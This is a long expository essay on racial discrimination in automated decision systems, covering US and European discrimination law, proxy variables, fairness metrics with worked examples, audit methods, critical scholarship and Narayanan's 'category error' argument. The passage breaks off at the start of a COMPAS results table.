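# Race, discrimination and justice in automated decision systems: the debate on algorithmic harm

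## Automated decisions and the meaning of discrimination

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps others make them. Employers use such systems to screen job applications, lenders to predict who will repay, courts to help set bail, and benefits offices to choose which claims to check for fraud. Much of the argument about them concerns race. A system may reject Black applicants more often than white ones, or make more mistakes about them, even though nobody intended it and the software never receives anyone's race. Whether that counts as discrimination depends on what the word means. Lawyers, statisticians and philosophers have defined it in several ways, and the same system can be discriminatory under one definition but not another.

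### Where the software sits

The California Civil Rights Council (2024), which writes the state's rules on job discrimination, counts a program as an automated-decision system if it makes decisions about job applicants or employees by itself or "facilitates" the decisions that people make about them. The word "facilitates" matters because much of this software leaves the final decision, at least formally, to a person.

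The simplest kind of automated decision system is a points-based score. In a city with too few public flats, the housing office might give applicants 20 points for overcrowding, 15 for a medical need and one for each month of waiting. A program adds up the points, and a housing officer, who has little left to decide, offers the next flat to the applicant with the most points. People chose every weight, and anyone can read the rule.

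Nobody chooses the weights in a trained model. A bank gives a program its records of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and the program works out which combinations of income, debts and job history went with repayment. The model's score then goes to an employee, who decides whether to lend. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called its label, and it can differ from what the decision maker cares about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, an employer wants reliable staff and uses recommendations from earlier bosses. If those bosses judged women more harshly than men for the same missed days, a model built on the recommendations reproduces that harsher judgment.

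A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, learns from enormous quantities of text to produce more text. A recruiter can give it 400 CVs and a job description and ask for the best twenty, even though no one has set weights for the vacancy or trained the model on the firm's past hires. The recruiter then reads and decides on only those twenty, so the software has already rejected the other 380 applicants, regardless of the firm's hiring policy.

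*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for the human's position: in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results). A clerk who signs every output without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) centres on this distinction between being a necessary link in a chain of decisions and being ready and able to correct the chain. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that this gave organisations an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop and do nothing more. The difference between full and partial automation often matters less for discrimination. Many of the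 risks are similar in both cases, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).

### Two legal ideas of discrimination

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race or another protected characteristic, such as sex or religion. For example, an employer might have hiring software deduct points from Black applicants. Such claims usually depend on intent. In *When Machines Discriminate*, the lawyer Chiraag Bains argues that this makes them difficult to apply to automated systems, because few designers set out to discriminate, and the data and code are often trade secrets or too complex for anyone to trace what happened.

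Disparate impact needs no intent. It covers a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The classic case is Griggs v. Duke Power, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 1971 against diploma and test requirements that kept Black workers out of better jobs and that the company had not tied to how well anyone did those jobs. As Bains states the test, a practice with such an effect is unlawful unless it serves a substantial and important interest and there is no less discriminatory way to design it. The second condition is important for software, since a developer can often build many models of about equal accuracy and compare their effects. (The Trump administration has moved to abandon the doctrine in federal enforcement, though it remains law.)

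European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of, for example, ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means to reach it. These terms match the American ones only roughly, because an organisation can commit direct discrimination in Europe without a motive to discriminate.

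### Sorting by race without seeing it

Deleting race from the data looks like an obvious cure. A little arithmetic shows why it may not work.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a firm. In group A, 75 applicants live south of the city's river and 25 live north of it. In group B, 25 live south and 75 live north. The firm's model has no field for race. Because southerners did better in the old personnel files, it selects 60% of southern applicants and 20% of northern ones, regardless of group. It therefore selects 50 people from group A (45 southerners and 5 northerners) and 30 from group B (15 southerners and 15 northerners).

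Two neighbours from different groups have the same chance, yet group A does far better overall. The side of the river is a proxy, a variable that carries information about race although race itself is not an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the real-world example of ZIP codes (US postal codes), which help predict loan repayment and which housing segregation has tied closely to race. Removing the ZIP code may not help much, because a model with hundreds of inputs can use other traits that together carry the same information. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued by the Justice Department and other federal agencies, lists correlation with protected classes among the ways automated systems can produce discriminatory outcomes.

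The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts of when a proxy is objectionable enough to treat as if it were race, and whether ZIP code qualifies depends on the account. On the first, a trait is a proxy if it correlates strongly with race. ZIP code qualifies in a segregated city, once someone has decided how strong the correlation must be. On the second, a trait is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome *because* it correlates with race. ZIP code does not qualify, since it also tracks wealth and income, which are themselves relevant to repayment. On the third, ZIP code is a proxy because past discrimination helps to explain why it correlates with race. On the fourth, ZIP code is a proxy if the lender chose it in order to exclude people by race. American courts have at times relied on intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans,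 almost all of whom were men, because there was no evidence that the legislature had adopted it to keep women out.

The loose statistical sense of "proxy" is enough to measure a disparity, but it is usually not enough to call the disparity wrong or illegal. Much confusion comes from conflating these two uses.

### The basic measures

Suppose someone knew how all 200 applicants would have done in the job. The figures below are invented, with the same 50 and 30 selections as in the river example.

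| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected, would do the job well | 35 | 21 |
| Selected, would not | 15 | 9 |
| Rejected, would have done the job well | 5 | 7 |
| Rejected, would not | 45 | 63 |
| **Selection rate** | 50% | 30% |
| **False positive rate** | 25% | 12.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 12.5% | 25% |
| **Share of the selected who would do well** | 70% | 70% |
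| **Share of the rejected who would have done well** | 10% | 10% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here, that is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6.

That number has a legal use. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against job discrimination, and its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures date from 1978. Under the guidelines, which the EEOC (2024) kept in force, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for a disparate effect. An impact ratio of 0.6 is well below the 0.8 threshold of this "four-fifths rule". An employer whose procedure fails the rule can still defend it by validating it, for instance with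 data showing that scores predict important elements of job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC discussed how these requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. It now wants to drop the guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

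The rule is rough, and the guidelines allow for that. If each group had ten applicants, with five selected from group A and three from group B, the ratio would also be 0.6, but one more selection from group B would raise it to 0.8. Agencies may therefore disregard a large gap that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. They may also act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant. Any ratio of selection rates can also hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a system accepts 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84 and the system passes, although it rejects the second group four times as often.

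Under the guidelines' "bottom line" provision, agencies will not usually examine the individual parts of a hiring process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. A screening model with a ratio of 0.6 could therefore go unexamined if later interviews offset the disparity.

Error rates, unlike selection rates, depend on whether the system's predictions were right. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags. Here the predicted outcome is doing the job well, and being flagged means being selected. The model selected 15 of the 60 people in group A who would not have done well, or 25%, and 9 of the 72 such people in group B, or 12.5%. The denominator is easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides by everyone flagged, which would give 15 out of 50 and 9 out of 30, a different quantity.

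The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag. The model rejected 5 of the 40 able applicants in group A and 7 of the 28 in group B, so an able person from group B was twice as likely to be rejected. In hiring, this error hurts applicants because being flagged leads to a job. When being flagged harms the person, as in a fraud investigation or a bail hearing, the harmful error is the false positive.

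A model is calibrated between groups if a given score corresponds to the same observed risk, or the same chance of success, in every group. This model gives only two scores, "select" and "reject", and it is calibrated because 70% of the selected applicants and 10% of the rejected applicants in each group would do well. Once an employer knows that the model selected an applicant, learning the applicant's group adds no information about their prospects. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose argument the encyclopedia summarises, defends a stricter version, in which a score of 0.7 must also correspond to a 70% chance. He holds that this is the only proposed statistical measure that fairness requires. The philosopher Lily Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups at once, and that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for all groups unless it is perfectly accurate.

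So the same model treats the groups equally by calibration but unequally by every other measure in the table. The measures diverge because 40 people in group A would do well and only 28 in group B would, a difference in what statisticians call the base rate. The dispute over COMPAS, a score that many US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, made this kind of conflict famous. Deciding which measure matters morally takes an argument about what people owe one another, which arithmetic can't provide. The encyclopedia criticizes researchers in the field for often leaving that argument unstated.

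A real employer could not complete this table, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It can calculate selection rates just by counting how many people applied and how many were selected, which helps explain why these rates are prominent in law.

### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders have an even harder time because they rarely have the code or the records. Their main tool is the audit study, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In the postal version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés and randomly assign each one a name, such as Emily or Lakisha. In these matched-application tests, the applications are identical except for a signal of race, such as a name or a dialect. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in replies to that signal.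 Sending actors in person isolates race less well because two people never differ only in race.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, adapted the audit study to internet platforms and distinguished five designs. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Sandvig and colleagues expected little from this, since no programmer writes a line that checks for race and then discriminates, and a system's behaviour depends on its data as much as its code. A noninvasive user audit gathers what ordinary users did and saw, through surveys or saved pages. It leaves the platform undisturbed, but people misremember, and without random assignment a worse result for poorer users could have many causes. In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries and stores the answers. This works for public information, but causes are again hard to identify. A sock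 puppet audit, in which programs pose as users who differ in some chosen respect, is closest to the housing studies. It gives researchers a great deal of control, but in 2014 they also risked prosecution under US computer-crime law. A crowdsourced audit replaces the programs with paid or volunteer humans. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, largely because people may lawfully do things on a website that scripts may not.

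These designs were meant for search engines and video sites. A welfare score has no public page to query, so they carry over only in part. Matched applications can also miss disparities between groups. Anyone who swapped the names on applications to the firm by the river would find no effect, because the model ignores names, and would miss an impact ratio of 0.6. The test is suited to detecting something like disparate treatment, but finding disparate impact requires comparing the results for whole groups.

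Other kinds of evidence cover some of what audits miss. A mathematical model can establish what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether they hold in a particular city. Accuracy tests run a system on cases with known answers, such as photographs of people whose identity the testers know, and produce error rates for each group. They do not measure what a police officer then does with a wrong answer. Records of real decisions show who got the job or the medical treatment, but firms and agencies seldom release them, and a gap between groups does not by itself show the cause. Comparisons with human decision makers supply a baseline, which matters because a biased model may have replaced a more biased clerk. Researchers who interview claimants and watch caseworkers can find harms that no dataset records, but they cover few offices. Lawsuits can force the release of internal documents,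 but many settle before a court has ruled on the facts, and an audit required by law may cover only the measures the statute prescribes.

The people who argue over this evidence ask different questions about it. Critical scholars study automated systems as products of social power and racial history, not only as technical objects. Algorithmic fairness researchers, many of them computer scientists, define and measure differences in how a system treats groups. AI safety researchers work on preventing AI systems from causing severe harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

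## How critical scholars say automated systems reproduce racial hierarchy

Critical scholars ask where an automated decision system's data, categories and purposes come from. They argue that software can maintain a racial hierarchy, a durable ranking of groups by wealth, safety and standing, even when everyone who builds and runs the software means well. They describe several ways this could happen, which are best considered separately because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

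### Sorting people by what they are worth

The oldest of these arguments is economic. In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described how credit bureaus, insurers and direct marketers used personal records to identify people, classify them and estimate each class's value to the business. People with high estimated value got attractive offers, while everyone else got worse terms or no offer at all. This sorting can reproduce racial hierarchy without racial hostility. If past exclusion left a group with less wealth, its members look like poor prospects, and firms have a commercial reason to treat them that way.

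Gandy's later book *Coming to Terms with Chance* (2009) examines how such disadvantages accumulate. A low credit score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes loans harder to repay, and a missed payment lowers the score again. Suppose people must pass five screening systems to get a decent job, flat and loan, and group B's pass rate at each is 90% of group A's. Each system satisfies the four-fifths rule, but group B's chance of passing all five is only about 59% of group A's (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), a gap that auditors miss if they check each system separately.

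Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) also starts from commerce. In 2011 Noble searched Google for "black girls" and got a first page full of pornography. She argued that Google makes its money from advertising and ranks pages higher when their owners invest in appearing for a phrase. Pornographers had made that investment, and Black girls didn't have the means to match it. Users, meanwhile, treated the results as something like a library catalogue. Google later changed the results for that search. The case is only partly relevant here, because a search engine ranks pages and does not decide who gets a loan, but the same mechanism could operate wherever a company tunes software for revenue and degrading treatment is a by-product.

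### Old controls in new forms

Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015) traces racial surveillance back to slavery. New York City's eighteenth-century lantern laws required enslaved Black and Indigenous people to carry a light after dark unless a white person accompanied them. Slave traders branded captives, which Browne treats as an early use of the body as an identity document. Browne argues that surveillance and racial classification developed together, and that makers of modern biometric systems, such as fingerprint or face scanners, inherited a white body as their default. This history is good evidence that racial surveillance has recurred in new forms, but determining whether a particular camera network is another instance requires evidence about that network.

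The best-known name for this kind of continuity is Ruha Benjamin's "New Jim Code", from *Race After Technology* (2019). Watson-Daniels explains in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) that the phrase plays on *The New Jim Crow*, a book that presents mass incarceration as a successor to the Jim Crow laws, which enforced a racial caste system in the United States. Benjamin uses the phrase for technologies that reproduce old inequalities while people believe they are more objective than what they replaced.

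Benjamin describes four forms of the New Jim Code. In "engineered inequity", designers build a ranking of people into the product, as with a beauty contest judged by software, which picked almost only white winners. "Default discrimination" happens when designers ignore the history behind their data, for example by training policing software on arrests. "Coded exposure" covers technology that makes Black people either hard to see, like film stock calibrated to white skin, or too easy to track. In "technological benevolence", a supposed remedy extends control, as when an ankle monitor gets someone out of jail but keeps them under surveillance at home.

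Watson-Daniels explains why such systems persuade people by drawing on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who studied how Americans justify racial inequality without mentioning race. Some appeal to equal opportunity in the abstract and ignore who had opportunities in the past. Others treat inequality as natural, blame the culture of the disadvantaged group, or concede that racism exists but hold that it no longer matters much. For instance, attributing residential segregation to people liking to live among their own kind ignores a well-documented history of discriminatory housing policy. A lender's model that uses postal codes omits that history by default.

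Two other arguments extend beyond American race relations. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that colonial relations have continued after the end of colonial rule. They point to poorly paid data labelling in poorer countries, and to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica testing campaign tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections. In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), Abeba Birhane objects to the ideal of the detached expert. According to Birhane's relational ethics, people become who they are through their relations with others, so the people a system harms know things about it that its designers do not. Birhane therefore argues that designers should start with those people, try to understand a social pattern before using it to make predictions, and expect ideas of fairness to keep changing. This is mostly a view about how to do research, and it would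 be hard to disprove with data.

### Race as a social relation

Datasets usually record race in one column with a handful of permitted values. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), all four then at Google, argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that this misdescribes race. They say that race is a relation between groups that institutions such as censuses, courts and labour markets have made and keep remaking, but that fairness researchers treat it as a fixed attribute of individuals.

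The data in the field's most famous dispute, over the reoffending score COMPAS, came from a sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. One of the journalists who analysed them told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the office had decided each defendant's race. It might have asked the defendant, copied another record or had an officer guess. A scheme that Hanna and colleagues adapt from the sociologist Wendy Roth shows that these methods measure different aspects of race.

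| Dimension of race | Usual way to measure it | Examples of what it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
| Reflected race | Asking people what race others take them to be | Perceived discrimination |
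| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, segregation |

The answers can differ for the same person. They can also change with the inequality that researchers want to explain. Hanna and colleagues cite survey research in which people who had lost a job or gone to prison sometimes reported a darker racial category afterwards. A recruiter who discriminates acts on the race he perceives, while the firm's auditor uses the race that applicants reported, and the two may not match.

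Hanna and colleagues would nonetheless keep racial categories. They reject a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to have an algorithm infer substitute categories from patterns such as segregation, partly because people would read the substitutes as race anyway. They advise studying racism as well as race. A survey they cite found that in nine of thirteen US jurisdictions, predictive policing software took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. An analyst can object to such a system without first calculating its error rates.

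A more radical argument concerns causation. Some fairness researchers hoped that causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, would settle which disparities count as discrimination. Their standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Judea Pearl, who developed the method, draws one arrow directly from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. On this view, the direct arrow represents discrimination, and the analyst measures it by holding the department fixed and imagining that the applicant's sex were different.

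The procedure assumes that the arrows are modular, which means that changing one leaves the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny this for sex and race, and explain why with an analogy to religion. Belief in the resurrection, attendance at Mass and acceptance of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of it, so it makes little sense to hold them constant while measuring the effect of being Catholic. Philosophers call this relation constitutive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that the tendency of men to apply to mathematics departments, and of admissions staff to associate mathematics with men, is likewise part of what sex currently means as a social status. In a world without that pattern, sex would mean something different, and it is unclear why its effects there should help us understand discrimination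 here.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of earlobes gives the point some force. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them is irrational and unkind, but most people would not put her in the same category as someone who rejects Black applicants. The difference, they argue, is that society does not steer people with attached earlobes towards particular subjects and jobs. If such patterns are what make racial discrimination a distinctive wrong, then a method that removes them to isolate race itself also removes what it was meant to detect.

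Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no procedure for deciding which features are constitutive, and without one, nearly any social difference between groups could qualify. They also accept that acting on a constitutive feature is not always wrong. Deciding when it is wrong requires a moral theory, so their argument moves the dispute to that question without settling it.

### What changing a name changes

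Law and social science often define racial discrimination as the difference that switching only a person's race would make to a decision. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this definition because it reduces race to something that could be switched separately. The usual objection is that nobody can switch a person's race.

Matched-application tests put different names on otherwise identical résumés. This changes only what the employer perceives, but a name can convey more than race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which distinctively Black names triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. Employers therefore interpret the rest of the résumé differently depending on the name, even when the text is the same.

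A little notation makes the disagreement exact. Let D be the race that a decision maker perceives, X the rest of the file and Y the decision. Researchers usually aim to estimate the average of

Y(D = Black, X = x) − Y(D = white, X = x).

The formula treats x as the same thing on both sides. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace x with "x, as read about a Black person" on the left and "x, as read about a white person" on the right. They give the example of a prosecutor who learns that the police arrested two people, one Black and one white, in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects that location for the Black arrestee but is surprised by it for the white one, so matching their files on location makes the two people differ in how unusual they seem.

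On this view, a test that changes only a name still measures how much the name altered the replies, because the names are randomly assigned. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that they do not dispute the moral conclusions drawn from much of this work, but they reject the claim that the test has isolated race with everything else equal. A researcher who worries that "Lakisha" suggests poverty might instead pick Black names with middle-class associations. If beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, that choice removes part of the effect under study. There may be a good reason to remove it, but it has to be a moral reason, about which beliefs an employer may fairly act on.

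Findings of no racial gap also become harder to interpret. In a 2022 study of prosecutors, Gaebler and colleagues found similar charging rates for Black and white arrestees with the same charges and number of prior arrests, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. Similar rates show fair treatment only if equal records ought to lead to equal charges. If police arrest Black people more readily, a prior arrest is weaker evidence of wrongdoing for a Black person, and a prosecutor who ignores this treats Black arrestees harshly. By the same reasoning, prosecutors who charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with identical records are not necessarily discriminating against white arrestees.

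Many readers will stop agreeing at this point. If decision makers may interpret the same fact differently depending on race, an employer could use the same reasoning to justify marking down Lakisha. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can answer that one practice makes allowance for injustice and the other adds to it. That answer depends on a theory of justice, and they mainly demand that researchers state theirs openly. Part of the question is also empirical, since experimenters can ask participants what they infer from a name about class, neighbourhood or criminal record.

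The argument also applies to the imaginary firm by the river, where a name test would find nothing. If living north of the river is part of what it means to belong to group B in that city, the firm's model still acts on group membership. A test that holds the address fixed cannot detect this, because its design treats address as separate from group membership.

### Fairness as the wrong frame

Other critics object to what computer scientists mean by "fairness". In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues criticise the engineering habit of isolating one component of a system and ignoring the rest. They name five traps, which a bail score can illustrate. Its designers may test the score without considering how judges use it (the framing trap), or move it to a county with different courts (portability). They may treat a formula as the whole meaning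 of fairness, which also involves procedure and argument (formalism). They may overlook how the score changes the behaviour of judges and police (the ripple effect), or never ask whether the court needed software (solutionism).

Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Where Fairness Fails* (2019) traces similar weaknesses in engineers' work on fairness to antidiscrimination law. Lawyers look for a culprit, and engineers have copied them by looking for biased data or a biased coder. Both tend to consider race and sex separately, which hides the position of Black women, and both ask who is disadvantaged without asking who benefits. They also concentrate on goods that institutions hand out, such as jobs and loans, and give less attention to dignity.

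Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), accepts that calibration and equal error rates conflict mathematically, but thinks the dilemma looks inescapable only because researchers study a single decision. His "substantive" fairness also considers the inequalities that give groups different base rates, and what institutions do with a score. A city that reduces the causes of rearrest, or stops jailing people for a high score, does some good whichever fairness formula it uses.

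*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticizes software that uses machine learning to predict what people will do and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. It lists seven recurring flaws. Several have nothing to do with race: social outcomes are hard to predict, an accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision, and a serious appeals process uses up the savings that justified the software. Because the flaws are common across so many applications, the four researchers think developers should have to show why their own system avoids them.

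### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan (2025) has since taken the argument further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He argues that only a whole decision-making system can be fair or unfair, so asking whether the algorithm inside it is fair is a category error. Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist who spent five years co-writing a textbook on fairness in machine learning, which he calls an exercise in disillusionment.

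He asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial because of what they might do, even if journalists had found that COMPAS made no more errors about Black defendants than about white ones. Some philosophers think the state should never lock people up for future crimes. Others object that defendants cannot understand or challenge the score. Neither objection compares one group with another, so no fairness metric can measure either one.

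Narayanan suggests that the frame prevailed, despite missing so much, because it gave computer scientists solvable problems, lawyers puzzles under existing statutes, and journalists a story that readers understood immediately. It also let advocates present redistribution as the technical enforcement of existing laws, and companies found it much less threatening than demands for reform. These are a former insider's impressions, and he admits that they are broad generalizations.

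Narayanan's main example is hiring. Vendors of screening software advertise that their products have passed bias audits. As far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the products predict how well anyone does the job. Some of the products rely on one-way video interviews, or on games that measure how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon. When reporters from Bavaria's public broadcaster tested a video tool called Retorio, it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

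A hiring tool that scored people more or less at random would treat all races alike and pass its audit. Narayanan thinks it would still demean applicants, who must perform for a machine and guess what it rewards. He adds that employers use such tools mostly on retail and call-centre workers, and seldom on the psychologists and engineers who build them. Fairness definitions miss that inequality because they apply to one system at a time. He suspects that employers buy the tools because they have no good way of identifying strong candidates, and software is cheap and hides this. A bias fix for such a tool is therefore "a bandage for a bandage". US law helps to explain the pattern. The federal guidelines generally call for validation only where a test has an adverse impact, so a worthless test that rejects every group equally can escape scrutiny.

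Few documented injustices have ended in a remedy. Narayanan names some remedies, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener that was biased against women, and credits them to public scrutiny and legal pressure. He attributes the lack of remedies in other cases to three root causes.

One possible cause of a racial disparity is an institution, such as a court or welfare office, that works badly for everyone. Fixing the problem takes a movement to reform that institution. Virginia Eubanks has made the same point about technology in social services. Reform movements exist in criminal justice, with mixed results.

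Another problem is the lack of procedural protections. Governments have used software to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, without giving them a chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal brought down the cabinet. Fairness researchers know that people need explanations and appeals, but Narayanan finds that organisations fix statistical disparities far more readily. Appeals need staff, and organisations automated in large part to save on staff. Vendors promise full automation, then point to fine print that makes a human responsible for the final decision when errors surface.

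The last is unresolved politics. In 2016 an investigation looked at which neighbourhoods got free same-day delivery from Amazon, and found that the service covered white residents at more than double the rate for Black residents. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates the effects of segregation, but asks how much one retailer has to do to repair the effects of a country's history, and who should decide. Researchers can write a fairness definition to match any answer. He thinks society can choose between them only through democratic politics, and that fairness researchers have neglected the slow work of changing public opinion.

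Narayanan instead proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the organisation, its software, its staff and the people it decides about, taken together. He disagrees with every stage of the process many technologists imagine, in which leaders set goals, machine learning finds the best policy and software applies it.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in advance, and that they learn what they prefer only by choosing between concrete policies. But a machine-learning system needs an explicit objective from the start, and the engineers who must supply it may pick whatever is convenient. Narayanan reports that the move to algorithms in organ transplantation put maximising overall benefit ahead of other moral considerations, with little public debate.

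Policies involve choices that a model's accuracy cannot settle, such as how dangerous a defendant must be before a court should detain him. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents dreaded jail so much that, by the researchers' estimate, no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. A welfare agency might likewise do more good by spending on extra places than on a better model of who needs them most.

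The officials who apply the policy can also affect its racial impact. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones. Within a county, both groups saw similar increases in release. Narayanan would like software that can explain its decisions, handle some appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to a person. In August 2025 he judged this to be some way off, given the language models of the time.

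Kentucky is Narayanan's best evidence, because nobody could have predicted that outcome from the score's own statistics, but those statistics still matter. A score that wrongly flags harmless Black defendants twice as often as harmless white ones gives every judge worse information about Black defendants, and Narayanan's own textbook treats unequal error rates as a warning sign. "Category error" is therefore too strong. His verdict that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" also rests on examples, not a count of cases.

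### Which of these claims could turn out false

Some of the critics' claims are easy to test. Gandy's account of accumulation would be wrong if researchers linked records across lenders, landlords and employers and found that a rejection by one did not make a rejection by the next more likely. If Browne is right about the default white body, biometric systems will make more errors on darker skin. Narayanan's suspicion that hiring software does not work would be refuted if vendors released good data showing that it predicts job performance. Noble's case is more ambiguous, because Google's correction could mean either that the company acts only when embarrassed or that a decent company fixed a mistake. Checking whether Google also corrected degrading results that nobody had publicised would help to distinguish the two explanations.

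The New Jim Code is much harder to test as a whole. Watson-Daniels finds it difficult to turn Benjamin's ideas into concrete scientific questions, partly because the book covers so many technologies. A deeper difficulty is that the theory can fit any result, and so predicts none. If a camera fails to recognise Black faces, that is coded exposure, and if it recognises them well, that may be coded exposure too. If engineers then repair it, critics can call the repair technological benevolence. The separate forms are easier to test. For example, anyone who thinks that ankle monitors extend control should expect them to increase the number of people under supervision without greatly reducing the number incarcerated, and officials could count both groups.

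Several of these writers also suggest that small technical fixes delay deeper reform. Narayanan, who is sympathetic, concedes that this claim is hard to test and that fairness work may be ineffective rather than harmful.

A sceptic could accept most of this and still ask what it has to do with software. Bank managers knew which neighbourhoods were Black long before anyone trained a model, and Narayanan admits that traditional job interviews are not very effective either. If the problem lies in the structure of society, human institutions are just as much at fault, and some researchers think that algorithms would discriminate less.

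The critics mostly accept the premise, and continuity with older institutions is Browne and Benjamin's thesis. Some also reject the choice between a biased judge and a biased score. Hanna and colleagues quote J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who wants researchers to reject the idea that human beings belong in cages at all. But the critics also argue that automation makes certain things worse. Benjamin thinks a score is harder to challenge because it seems objective. Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, whom Narayanan cites, point out that an official can use an unfamiliar case to rethink the rule, while a trained model applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence.

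These replies are reasonable, but they depend on differences between people and software that a history of racism in both cannot establish. Some differences favor software. Narayanan notes that bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions. Discretion also gives a prejudiced official room to act, and human institutions don't always allow discretion anyway. Narayanan retells the story of Viana Ferguson, a Facebook moderator who found a photograph of a white family with a Black child, captioned to say that a home is not a home without a pet. Ferguson wanted to remove it but could not persuade her manager, apparently because the rules did not cover an insult that depended on reading the picture and the caption together.

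## What mathematical models show: COMPAS and predictive policing

Narayanan objected to COMPAS on the grounds that jailing people for what they might do could be unjust even if the score made no more errors about Black defendants than about white ones. COMPAS did make far more errors of one kind about Black defendants, and the debate over why led to the best-known theorem in the field. Anyone can check a theorem without seeing a company's code, which makes it unusual evidence in this debate. But a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and they often don't hold in policing.

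### The dispute over COMPAS

A company then named Northpointe developed COMPAS. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail. The software combines 137 items, some from official records, into scores from 1 to 10. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Race is not an input. ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias*, which accused the score of bias against Black people, reported that Northpointe kept its exact calculations secret but told reporters that they include education and whether the defendant has a job.

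According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept only those from before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% had matching errors. The reporters treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missed hearings.

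| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
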